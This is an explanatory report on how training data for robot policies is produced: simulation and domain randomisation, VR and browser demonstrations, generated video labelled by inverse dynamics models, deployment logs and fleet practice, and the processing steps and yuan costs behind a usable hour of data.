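Here $\xi$ is one random setting of the simulator, such as a particular terrain, friction and body weight. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all settings and attempts. A policy can't score well on this average by exploiting the quirks of one simulated floor. If the real floor lies within the range of the simulated ones, it is another variation of the floors used in training.

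The robotics company Skild says it trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and that the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Nearly every maker of humanoids now trains walking in simulation, which is stronger evidence that the method works than Skild's own account.

Walking suits the method because even a failed attempt gets a useful score. A robot that falls after three steps scores higher than one that falls after two. The contacts are also fairly simple, mostly between the feet and the ground. Handling objects usually has neither advantage.

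### Hammering a nail

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) tested a simulated five-fingered hand that could move in 24 independent ways. The hand had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. When it was rewarded only for driving the nail all the way in, its random attempts never succeeded, so training had nothing to reinforce.

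The researchers then tried a shaped reward, which gives points for progress towards the goal. The hand learned in the equivalent of 50 hours of robot time, but it held the hammer in an unnatural way. Designing such a reward also takes careful work for every new task. Finally, they rewarded only success again and added 25 demonstrations, which people had recorded in virtual reality with a sensor glove. The hand now needed about six hours and moved more like a person's.

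The demonstrations helped in two ways. The policy first learned to imitate them, which was not enough by itself: it could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. But from there, trial and error sometimes led to success. The demonstrations also stayed in the calculation that adjusted the policy:

$$g = \sum_{\text{attempts}} A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} w_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

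$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^{k} \times A_{\max}$$

$A(s,a)$ measures how much better than expected action $a$ turned out in situation $s$, and $A_{\max}$ is its highest value in the current attempts. The first sum makes successful actions more probable. The second, weighted by $w_k$, pulls the policy towards the demonstrations. Apart from changes in $A_{\max}$, this weight shrinks by 5% in each training round $k$. Training the hand took 55 rounds, by which time this shrinkage alone had cut the weight to 6% of its starting value, so the policy could improve on the demonstrations.

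All of these hours are simulated, and the researchers did not test on a physical hand. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on real hardware, found a smaller benefit, with 20 demonstrations halving the learning time on tasks such as turning a valve. Understanding AI attributes the odd hammer grip partly to inaccurate friction in the simulator. The shaped reward is probably the main cause, as Rajeswaran and colleagues argue, because the grip improved with demonstrations in the same simulator.

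### Demonstrations through a browser

People can also record demonstrations in simulation, without occupying a robot. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where anyone can steer a virtual robot arm with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. The simulator runs in the browser, and a program checks whether the task is complete before uploading the recording. The dataset has 50,129 demonstrations of 207 tabletop tasks. More than 70,000 people contributed, so on average each supplied less than one of the demonstrations in the dataset.

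Browser recordings capture only six to eight steps a second and contain pauses and jerky movements. The researchers cut the pauses, smooth the movements and convert everything to 20 steps a second. They then replay the recordings in a more realistic simulator with different lighting, textures and camera positions. Only 86% of the smoothed and converted demonstrations still succeeded when the researchers ran them again, so buyers have reason to ask whether a supplier repeats the success check after cleaning and drops the recordings that fail.

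Zhao and colleagues used the data for extra pretraining of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. Its success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 83.9% to 88.8%. The same number of trajectories from another simulated collection, RoboCasa365, lowered it to 57.5%. For physical robots, they report only a few example runs of grasping and pick-and-place, with no success rates. They call transfer to real robots an open challenge.

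### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. Part of the gap is visual, because rendered images differ from camera images. The physical part is harder to remove. Goldberg traces it to contacts that change during a movement, small material deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic surface features. Engineers can hardly measure these effects, let alone model them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The robot can't reverse that mistake, whereas a walking robot can often correct a misjudged step with the next one.

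*Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real training data on seven tasks, such as pressing a button and sweeping up rubbish. When trained on 50 raw simulated trajectories per task, π0.5 succeeded in an average of 9% of attempts on a physical arm, compared with 64% when trained on the same number of real trajectories.

Combining simulated and real data works better than using simulation alone. NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a summary of the company's research, reports that adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised success rates by an average of 38%, even when there were already 400 real demonstrations. It recommends prioritizing matching camera viewpoints and varied simulations over photorealism.

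### The Allen Institute's study

In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, tried to close the gap without any real robot data. They avoided the hammer problem by not relying on trial and error. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, so an ordinary planning program can work out how to do a simple task. The program picks a grasp from a prepared list, rejects any that would hit something or that the arm can't reach, and plans the movement in stages. If it drops the object, it starts again. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, which made up about 80% of attempts at picking up objects but only 25% of attempts at opening things such as drawers and cabinets. The policy then learned to imitate the planner using camera images.

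The dataset contains 5,704 hours of trajectories in 94,200 simulated environments. It covers two robots but only six kinds of task. The researchers randomised the lighting, textures, friction, weight distribution, camera positions and starting positions, and added small errors to the planner's movements. With 100 graphics processors (GPUs), they generated about 88 hours of data per hour, and each hour of data cost $2 to $5 in computing. They estimate that each GPU produced 2.6 times as much data as a person teleoperating a robot.

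Researchers tested the trained policy, MolmoBot, on a real arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. Each policy made 120 attempts to move a rigid object, such as a mug, a banana or a screwdriver, to a bowl, box or other target.

| Policy | Robot data used in training | Success, all four rooms | Success, kitchen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% | 70% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% | 63% |
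| π0's design, retrained | Simulated | 46.7% | 53% |
| π0 | Real | 9.2% | 20% |

The comparison between the two versions of π0 is the fairest test of the data, because both have the same design. Much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 seems to come from camera placement. In the kitchen, the external camera stood roughly where it does in DROID, the teleoperation dataset on which Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned π0.5. MolmoBot succeeded there in 21 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 19, which is practically a tie. This is still a strong result for MolmoBot, because π0.5 had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

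Opening doors transferred less well. A policy trained only on doors opened 78% of them in simulation but succeeded in two of nine attempts on real ones. Hardware faults affected five of those nine attempts, so the true gap may be smaller.

The researchers left out tasks that depend on delicate contact and objects that change shape. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, they list fitting a peg into a hole, handling cloth, rope or food, and anything that requires accurate simulation of fluids or grains. Some of the real-world tests involved a towel, but only as a place to put rigid objects such as a pill bottle or a banana. The study therefore shows that a company may need far fewer recordings of robots moving rigid objects, but it doesn't show how the company could get data for folding laundry or assembling electronics.

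### Whether variety can outweigh inaccuracy

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute's study, told Understanding AI that the team was betting on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the gap. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, similarly argues that a model that learns to adapt to enough different simulated worlds and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

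As with walking, the simulator doesn't need the exact friction value if the policy has trained on a range that includes it. But this works only if the simulator can reproduce the real behaviour at some setting. A simulator that models cloth as a rigid block, for example, can't make it crease at any friction value.

Variety can also make learning harder. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their simulated hand to move objects of different sizes and weights. Trial and error with shaped rewards did not produce a reliable policy in the time it took to master a single object. With demonstrations, the hand learned to handle the whole range.

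*MolmoB0T* tests how the amount and variety of training data affect performance. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 environments made the robot better at picking up objects. Adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 hardly changed performance. More types of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off. The researchers suspect that the shapes of objects and the ways of grasping them matter more than the scenery, which the model could already interpret from its earlier training on images. Each result on the real robot is based on only 30 attempts.

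A better test of the optimists' claim would use a task that depends on contact or soft materials, such as plugging in a connector or folding a towel. Researchers would train two copies of the same policy, one on simulated data and one on real recordings, then run both on the same robot with the same cameras. They would widen the range of simulated friction, stiffness and shape while keeping the number of trajectories fixed. If the variety of simulated data matters more than its inaccuracy, the simulated policy's success rate on the real robot should keep rising until it matches that of the policy trained on real recordings. If it levels off far below that, the simulator is probably missing something that randomisation can't supply.

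### Generated video

Video world models can also generate data on cloth and liquids, without using physics equations. These are neural networks that have learned from large amounts of footage to predict how a scene will continue. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used them to make training data for robots. It first fine-tuned a video model on teleoperated recordings of one robot, so that the model learned how that robot looks and moves. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction, the model then generated a video of the robot doing the task.

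The video contains no motor commands, so a second network has to infer them. This inverse dynamics model, $D$, receives two frames and estimates the actions that would lead from one to the other:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{t:t+H} = D(o_t,\, o_{t+H})$$

The frames $o_t$ and $o_{t+H}$ are $H$ steps apart, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{t:t+H}$ is the estimated chunk of actions between them. The network learns to make this estimate from real recordings of the robot, in which both the frames and the actions are known. It then labels the whole generated video, moving along it one step at a time. Latent actions, the short codes that developers also use for video of people, worked about as well as the estimated actions in simulated tests. The researchers then trained a policy on the labelled videos, usually together with real recordings.

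The method was tested on nine real tasks, including folding towels, wiping up liquid and hammering. Most tasks had only 10 to 13 real recordings, supplemented with 40 to 300 generated ones.

| Robot | Tasks | Real recordings only | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

More surprisingly, generated videos also improved the robot's performance on actions its operators had never demonstrated. The researchers had 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down, all in one place. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 new actions, such as opening a microwave or watering flowers, and trained the policy on those videos alone. The average score, which included partial credit on some tasks, rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. In new surroundings, it rose from zero to 28.5%.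 These scores are far too low for paid work, but teleoperation would have required new recordings for each action.

NVIDIA reports that it used this method to develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of spending nearly three months collecting data by hand. The method saves labour but requires a lot of computing. For one experiment, Jang and colleagues generated 240,000 samples in 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes per sample. The Allen Institute's physics simulator needed about 14 GPU-seconds per successful trajectory, although the two projects used different processors and clip lengths.

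### How errors in the video reach the policy

A generated video can show a robot picking up a cup when its gripper is a few centimetres in front of it. The two appear to touch in a flat image, and the video model continues the scene as if the grasp had worked. The inverse dynamics model then extracts the movements that missed, and they go into the dataset as a successful demonstration. A real robot trained on this data learns to close its gripper on air. Jiang and colleagues found such a case by replaying the extracted actions in a physics simulator, where the grasp failed.

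The robot can also change shape in the video. *RoboDream* (2026) notes that most of these systems generate the robot together with its surroundings, which can produce arms with the wrong proportions or impossible movements. Even when the video is realistic, the inverse dynamics model can infer the wrong actions from it. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) stresses that such errors matter more in robotics than in ordinary video generation, because the policy learns from the videos as if they were expert demonstrations.

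Jiang and colleagues replayed each set of extracted actions in simulation and kept the sets that completed the task. A π0.5 policy trained only on these succeeded in 55% of attempts on the real robot, averaged over the seven tasks. The average fell to 42% when a fifth of the training data consisted of trajectories that had not passed this check, and to 24% when the share was half. With checked data and five real recordings per task, the policy succeeded in 66% of attempts, about the same as with 50 real recordings and no generated data.

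*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang et al., 2026) checks whether the actions extracted from a generated video match it, since a video can look plausible even when they don't. It runs the actions on a simulated robot and compares the robot's motion with the motion in the video. On a simulated benchmark, this filter raised the success rate from 22.7% to 29.3% with 300 demonstrations for fine-tuning, but by only 0.6 percentage points with 1,000. The filter therefore seems most useful where real data is scarcest. On a real humanoid, the full method, which also varies the scenery, raised success on a new action from zero to 25%.

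Replay in a simulator can catch a missed grasp, but it can't be more accurate than the simulator, so a grip that works in replay may slip on a real wet glass. Errors also build up when a policy practises inside a world model, because each predicted scene becomes the starting point for the next. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a network that estimates how reliable each eight-frame stretch of predicted video is, so that training can adjust the reward accordingly. The paper acknowledges that this estimate doesn't guarantee that the physics is right.

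World models have recently begun to be used to generate failed attempts, which many collectors of real data discard. Human reviewers checked the videos generated for *FailureGen* (2026), and filtering removed 9.8% of the industrial videos and 11.2% of those in a second collection.

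## Using the logs of robots already at work

Deployment logs are the data that robots record while they do paid work. They capture real friction and mistakes, which a simulator can only approximate, and revenue from the work helps pay for them. Thousands of industrial robots already run around the clock, but Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data.

Much of that data would be of little use anyway. Most industrial robots repeat one programmed movement, such as welding the same seams on one car body after another, so after the first few recordings, further ones add almost nothing. The records that a factory does keep may also sit in separate systems. The robot's controller logs joint positions, a camera further down the line photographs the finished weld, and a quality database stores the inspection result. A model can't learn which movement caused a bad weld unless a shared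 clock and a part number connect these records.

### What a log must contain

A policy can learn from a log that keeps all of the following together:

| Part of the log | Why training needs it |
|---|---|
| Camera images and joint positions at each step | They are the policy's input |
| The movement the robot made at each step | It is what the policy may learn to imitate |
| The instruction | The same scene can call for different movements |
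| Success or failure of the attempt | It helps to separate good movements from bad ones |
| Who was in control, the policy or a person | A person's corrections are usually more reliable |
| Robot, attempt and step numbers, and the policy's version | They match each movement to the image that prompted it |

The identifying numbers help keep false examples out of the training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy, which ran on distant servers. If a robot's software crashed and restarted, a movement calculated from an old image could arrive late and be stored beside a new image. This would create a false training example without producing an error message. The system therefore labels every message with the process that sent it and discards late replies.

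Complete logs are also large. The log of one attempt at packing a phone box, with three small images at each of about 3,500 steps, takes up 1.58 gigabytes before compression. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, which would fill about 15.5 terabytes at that size. A factory with no plans to train a model has little reason to keep that much data.

### The feedback loop and its starting problem

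Robotics companies hope for a feedback loop they call a data flywheel. Robots work for customers and record what happens, developers use the logs to train a better policy, and the improved robots win more work and record more data. Understanding AI points out that the companies with the best robots could collect the most high-quality data and improve their robots further.

Deepak Pathak of Skild described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to the newsletter. Robots have to do some useful work before they can produce such data, but getting them to that point probably takes a lot of data. A company therefore needs another source for its first recordings.

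Goldberg proposes starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly do, such as sorting parcels, and then expanding into related jobs. Waymo's robot taxis are another example. They already operate in several American cities, and remote staff guide them through unfamiliar situations.

Companies can also put a robot to work before it is fully reliable if people step in when it fails. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies that use its models in paid work. Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses, with remote staff ready to help. An Ultra robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human help. Recordings of that help are valuable training data because they show situations the policy couldn't handle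 and how a person resolved them.

When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the pretraining of its π0.6 model, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. This is unusually direct evidence that data from a customer can improve the robots that serve it. However, it is unclear how many loads the comparison covered, or how much of the data came from paid work rather than demonstrations.

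### Ambi Robotics

Satish, Mahler and Goldberg explain in *PRIME-1* that training in simulation let Ambi Robotics sell a parcel-sorting machine without first collecting a large real dataset. The machine picks up parcels with suction cups and combines learned models with classical engineering. By January 2025, Ambi had installed more than 80 of them.

Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 200,000 hours of data, or about 500 parcels an hour. A machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person deals with it. If "a few" means three, the machines drop 0.6% of parcels, and the data include about 600,000 drops, almost twice the number of trajectories in the RoboMIND 2.0 teleoperation dataset.

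These hours are not equivalent to hours of teleoperation, though. PRIME-1, the model Ambi trained on its logs, used 20 million of the more than one billion images, and its pretraining used no robot movements. The network learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, which requires working out three-dimensional shapes. Satish and colleagues then trained it to estimate distances and to predict whether a suction grasp would succeed. Its errors were 19% and 16% lower, respectively, than those of the models Ambi's machines had been using. The tests used stored images, so they don't show how many fewer parcels the machines would drop.

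In February 2026, Ambi Robotics reported that its robots had logged more than 250,000 hours and 150 million parcels, and it expected to pass 500,000 hours by the end of the year. It would have to record about as many hours in ten months as in its entire history, so either its fleet is growing very fast or it counted hours differently in the forecast.

### How far sorting data can carry

Ambi's next machine, AmbiStack, stacks boxes on pallets. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Introduces AmbiStack, an AI-Powered Robotic Stacking Solution for Warehouse Operations* (2025) quotes the company's technology chief, Jeff Mahler, as saying that stacking began with reinforcement learning in simulation and would improve with data from working machines. PRIME-1 supplied the three-dimensional perception. Ambi Robotics says AmbiStack reached the market three times faster than the sorting machine. The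 company already had software, engineers and customers by then, so the data was not the only reason for the faster launch.

Ambi has also used the logs for a task that involves no movement. Mahler told Vision Systems Design, in *Next‑Gen Vision and OCR for Supply Chain Operations*, that the company used them with simulated data to train software that reads labels and identifies items.

All of these jobs involve parcels. When Satish and colleagues pretrained on public image collections instead of Ambi's own, the error in estimating distances was 23% higher, so parcel images will probably prepare a model poorly for a kitchen. Suction grasps also provide no examples of using fingers, pulling cloth straight or pushing in a plug. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), Goldberg claims only that the logs close the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

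### Learning from corrections and practice

A robot's own attempts are risky training data, because a policy that simply copied them would repeat its mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a way to learn from good and bad attempts together. They started with a Physical Intelligence model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and post-trained it on demonstrations of one task, such as folding laundry. They then repeated these steps:

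1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, called a value function, learns from all the attempts so far. It looks at the camera images and predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. For an attempt that is going to fail, it learns to predict a very large number.
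3. Software uses these predictions to score each movement by whether it brought success closer than expected.
4. Software labels each movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its score passes a threshold for that task. The experts' corrections always get the positive label.
5. The policy trains on all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot next attempts the task, it receives the positive label every time, so it favours the kind of movement that went with that label in training.

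The score in step 3, called the advantage, is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $V$ is the value function's prediction of the steps remaining, written as a negative number. The reward $r_k$ is −1 for every step before the end, so the rewards over $N$ steps add up to $-N$. Suppose a robot is folding a towel and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops a corner and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

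Labels make failures usable for training. Su and colleagues kept only the human corrections from the attempts of DeMaVLA, their towel-folding model. With labels, a policy can also learn what a bad movement looks like without becoming more likely to make it.

Corrections alone are not enough. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over from the robot disrupts its work, that experts vary in how well they correct it, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own practice to refine the rest.

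### Measured gains

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. After practice, the model's throughput more than doubled on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. Much of the gain probably came from speed, since cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would raise throughput by only an eighth. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

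In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the robot practises only the hardest step of a task, such as pushing in an Ethernet plug. The large model stays fixed while a small network learns to adjust the robot's movements. Training on the plug took two hours, but the robot spent only 15 minutes of that producing data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest. Half of the final policy's attempts were faster than any of the teleoperated demonstrations.

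In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 AgiBot robots to improve a single policy for eight tasks, from restocking shelves to making tea. These robots received updated policies as they worked, whereas Amin and colleagues had collected data in batches and retrained after each one. The policy scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.85 for the researchers' own version of the π*0.6 method. The scores for the four longest tasks include partial credit.

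*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no corrections after the initial training. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It then finds the ten most similar moments in the fleet's successful attempts, which may come from other robots. The policy trains more often on what the robots did next in those successful attempts. It never imitates movements from the failed attempts.

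| Study | Task | Data from practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Amin and colleagues | Assembling boxes | 1,920 attempts, 720 of them with corrections | Throughput doubled |
| Physical Intelligence | Plugging in an Ethernet cable | 15 minutes | Median attempt cut from 228 steps to 66 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight tasks | About 60 hours on 16 robots | Average score up from 0.76 to 0.95 |
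| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Packing a phone box | One working day on 96 robots | Success up from 79.2% to 98.3% |

The phone-box result comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same model. Failures fell by 92%. People steering the robots remotely succeeded in only 75% of attempts.

Training on these logs doesn't always improve a policy, however. With 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search for similar moments and trained on randomly chosen successful attempts, it reached only 64.2%, which is worse than before it practised. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools. The researchers suspect that a small fleet doesn't record enough kinds of success to match its failures. Larger fleets also recorded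 more hours, so the experiment can't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data made the difference.

Early results can also mislead a company into thinking its logs are useless. When Amin and colleagues trained the robot to assemble boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

Some gains are much smaller. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model chooses between the policy and scripted skills. The system retrains the policy on demonstrations it selects from its own runs. On three real tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

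### Limits of the loop

Most of these results come from practice that researchers arranged, not from paid work. In the 96-robot run, people had to mark every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watch for danger. This kept an average of 65 robots working at any moment outside the lunch break, but a customer's warehouse has no staff to put a phone, a charger and a manual back on the table every four minutes. Amin and colleagues also list labels, corrections and resets among the work that people still have to do. Paid jobs need less resetting because new parcels or clothes keep arriving, but someone or something still has to judge the outcome.

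Robots also record only the jobs they already do. Adding more sorting robots produces more sorting data but no laundry data. Better general models may reduce this problem. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matched the company's specialist models on a wide range of tasks and enabled a new robot to fold laundry without folding data from that robot. This suggests that logs from one kind of robot can help another kind, but some robot must still have done similar work.

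As a robot improves, its logs contain fewer failures to learn from. At the initial failure rate of 20.8%, the 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run would include about 2,050 failures. At the final rate of 1.7%, the same number of attempts would include about 160. The remaining failures are likely to be the unusual ones, so a fleet has to work much longer before each kind recurs. Ambi can make up for this with the volume of work its robots do, which a company with ten robots can't match.

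Finally, the robot company may not have the right to use the logs. Warehouse pictures can show names and addresses, and factory pictures can show unreleased products. TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* (roughly, "Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?") reports that companies selling robot models often face demands for private installation and compliance with data rules. If a model runs on the customer's own computers, its logs can stay there too. Ambi has passed an outside audit of how it safeguards customer data, but such an audit doesn't determine whether the company may train on that data.

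In October 2026, Physical Intelligence launched a service in which customers upload their own recordings and the company fine-tunes a model for them. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers testing the model on their robots and using its failures to decide what to record next. Customers therefore run much of the feedback loop and choose which recordings to upload. An investor or buyer should ask how many hours of logs a robot company is allowed to use to train models for other customers, because that number could be far smaller than the hours its robots have worked.

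## Turning recordings into training data and what an hour costs

Robot logs, head-camera video and gripper recordings all need work before a model can learn from them. Software and people align the sensor data, cut the recordings into clips, discard the bad ones and describe the rest in words. This work can cost several times as much as the recording, and much of the material is thrown out.

### From raw video to clips

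Recordings should go through the cheapest checks first, because every later step costs money for each hour of video that reaches it. *HubEgo-100K*, whose contributors film with phones, first removes footage from any phone that was not on the person's head. *HumanNet* (2026), which gathers a million hours of video of people from the internet, drops unsuitable channels and duplicate entries before it processes any clips.

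Software also has to align the images and sensor readings in time. HubEgo checks this alignment and keeps every original sensor reading so that a buyer can redo it.

Next, a checker looks for unusable clips. 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (roughly, "Who is earning the robots' tuition fees?"), lists the usual faults: an unfinished task, a blocked view, a sensor dropout, or images out of sync with the commands. The checker also looks for faces, phone screens and trade secrets. Some faulty clips can still be used. If only one of the worker's hands is in view, *Open-HumanWAM* keeps the clip and trains the model on that hand alone.

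Segmentation divides a recording into separate actions. For example, *CausalWM* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts how scenes will change, splits a robot recording labeled "Heat Sandwich" into three events and gives each its own caption. With one label for all three, the model would have had little information about which words described which movement.

Idle stretches also have to be removed, such as the minutes the worker spends waiting for a dryer to finish. They add little information, and a policy trained on them copies them. But too strict a filter would also remove pauses that a job requires, such as holding two parts together while glue sets.

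Video of bare hands also needs estimates of the hands' movements. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) stores these in the same format as robot movements and filters out poor reconstructions. This produced 1,478 hours of clips from six video collections. *Open-HumanWAM* adds a check for sudden jumps. If a towel hides a hand and its estimated position jumps 20 centimetres between two frames, at 30 frames a second, the hand would have had to move at six metres a second. *Open-HumanWAM* deletes such frames and splits the clip there, so the model doesn't learn the jump as a movement.

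Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies, because two videos of the same person folding the same towels on different days share no frames. Software can compare numerical summaries of the clips and flag pairs that are too similar. HubEgo uses a simpler way to limit repetition, rebalancing the hours among types of task.

Duplicates can also come from different suppliers. In *对话 EgoScale 创始人* (roughly, "A conversation with the founder of EgoScale"), 向欣 (2026) interviews Yuan Rizheng, who says that labour agencies film the same workers in the same places for one data company after another. Yuan's Chinese data company shares its name with NVIDIA's study. He says a large customer looked at 40 or 50 samples and told him that several suppliers' data looked identical. Yuan competes with those suppliers, but a buyer can test his claim by comparing the places and people in each supplier's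 samples.

### How Xiaomi labelled 100,000 hours

Traditionally, a person watches each robot recording, marks where every action begins and ends, and writes an instruction for it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* calls this prohibitive for more than 100,000 hours of handheld gripper data and describes an automatic method.

Xiaomi's software cut each trajectory into clips of equal length, regardless of where an action began. It sent each clip to Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, which described how the grippers and the objects they handled had changed during the clip. For a towel, the description might be that the left gripper has lifted a corner and the cloth now hangs half off the table. The robot model then learned to make the movements that lead from the state at the start of the clip to the one described.

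When all clips are the same length, nobody has to judge when a task like "fold the towel" ends, which people can disagree about. Every clip still has a first and a last state to compare.

To save time, some programs cut clips and held them in memory while others kept hundreds of requests to the vision-language model running at once. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks, a rate of roughly 300 hours of recordings every hour. Even working at playback speed, 1,250 people would need ten eight-hour days to do the same job.

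Xiaomi still needed human work for post-training, which had to teach the model to follow commands. People divided more than 7,200 hours of robot recordings into actions, and Qwen3.5 wrote the instructions for those actions. People divided another 1,000 hours of gripper data and labelled it themselves.

A vision-language model can also describe something that didn't happen, which Yuan names as one of the problems in automating the data company's processing. The company still has about 800 people working on labelling and combines automatic labels with human checks.

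### Three counts of hours

A supplier may quote the hours recorded, the hours the collection platform accepted, or the hours the customer accepted. 易 warns that these numbers often differ. As a test, 易 spent about 30 minutes wiping tables and doing other chores for Mifeng Pai, the gig-work service, which accepted a little over 20 minutes. The platform rejects footage if something blocks the lens or the task is incomplete. The customer may later reject footage that the platform accepted, because the movement data has gaps or the task doesn't match the order. By then the supplier has paid for labour, equipment and processing.

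The usable share of recordings varies widely. Yuan claims that 80% of the company's recordings are usable, and that many rivals manage only 50% or even 10%. A data company told 降噪NoNoise that at least one in three or four of its recordings is usable, and that the industry considers this fairly efficient. 降噪NoNoise estimates that an eight-hour teleoperation shift yields two to three hours of usable data. Most of these rates seem to come from the suppliers' own checks, so customers probably count less of the data as usable.

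The share of the same recordings that is kept can also vary widely between projects. *HuRo* (2026), which turns human video into robot training data, kept 92.7% of what it took from EgoVerse, a collection that comes with hand poses. *CausalWM* kept only 352 of EgoVerse's 1,177 hours, or 30%. The two rates may not be directly comparable, because the *HuRo* figure counts only material that entered its processing. Across all five of its sources, *HuRo* kept 1,317 of 3,299 hours, or 40%.

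None of the three counts measures whether the data improves a robot. XDOF, the startup behind the ABC-130K dataset, described a test of this in June 2026, according to 降噪NoNoise. After training on its first demonstrations, a robot folded a T-shirt in 20 of 20 attempts. XDOF then added more demonstrations, all of which ended with a folded shirt and would have passed a check for completed tasks, and the robot's score fell to two and then to zero. The new recordings contained hesitation, repeated grasps and pointless adjustments, which the policy imitated.

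### Prices and pay

An hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, according to an unnamed industry expert who spoke to the newsletter ChinaTalk and is cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The expert's processing figure is the best available. A yuan is worth roughly 14 US cents. The market prices and the platform's pay in this table come from 易.

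| What the money pays for | Yuan per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Data gathered without a robot, market price | 100–300 | November 2026 |
| Teleoperated robot data, market price | 500–1,000 | November 2026 |
| Pay on Mifeng Pai, per accepted hour | 20, or up to 45 with bonuses | October 2026 |
| Capturing footage | About 100 | October 2026 |
| Processing that footage | 500–700 | October 2026 |

Collectors keep less than the table suggests. Renting a Mifeng camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise. At the base rate, a collector needed almost one accepted hour a day to cover the promotional rent and almost two to cover the normal rent. EconoTimes reports that Gao Bo earned 20 yuan an hour filming household chores six hours a day.

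The market price and the processing cost can't both apply to the same product, because a supplier that spends 600 yuan processing an hour of video would lose money selling it for 300. The cheaper hours are probably raw or mostly machine-processed video, while the expert was probably describing footage prepared to a customer's order, with checked labels and movements. Buyers comparing quotes need to know which processing steps each price includes.

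### What a usable hour costs

If the platform checks recordings before the expensive processing starts, the cost of a usable hour is

$$C = \frac{c/a_1 + p}{a_2}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of capturing an hour, $p$ is the cost of processing one, $a_1$ is the share of recorded hours that the platform accepts, and $a_2$ is the share of those that the customer accepts. This example uses the expert's 100 yuan for capture, 600 yuan for processing, which is the middle of the range, and Yuan's 80% for the platform's acceptance rate. Suppliers don't usually publish the customer's rate, so the example uses 80% for that too, as an assumption. Of 100 recorded hours, the platform accepts 80 and the customer accepts 64. Each usable hour costs (100 / 0.8 + 600) / 0.8, or about 906 yuan.

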